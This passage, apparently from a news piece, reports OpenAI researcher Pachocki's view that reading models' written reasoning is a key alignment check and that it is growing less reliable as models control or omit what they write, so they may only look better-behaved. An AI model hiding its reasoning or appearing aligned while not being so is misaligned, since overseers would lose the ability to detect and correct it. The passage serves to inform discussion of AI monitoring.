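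Pachocki reports similar progress at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he thinks being able to check whether an alignment method worked is arguably more important than the method itself. OpenAI's main check is to read a model's written reasoning. The company avoids rewarding or penalizing that reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

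This check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling what they write while they reason, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to restore some of the lost reliability by also monitoring models' internal activity. If he can't, post-training might keep producing better-behaved models after developers can no longer tell whether the models are better or only look it. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
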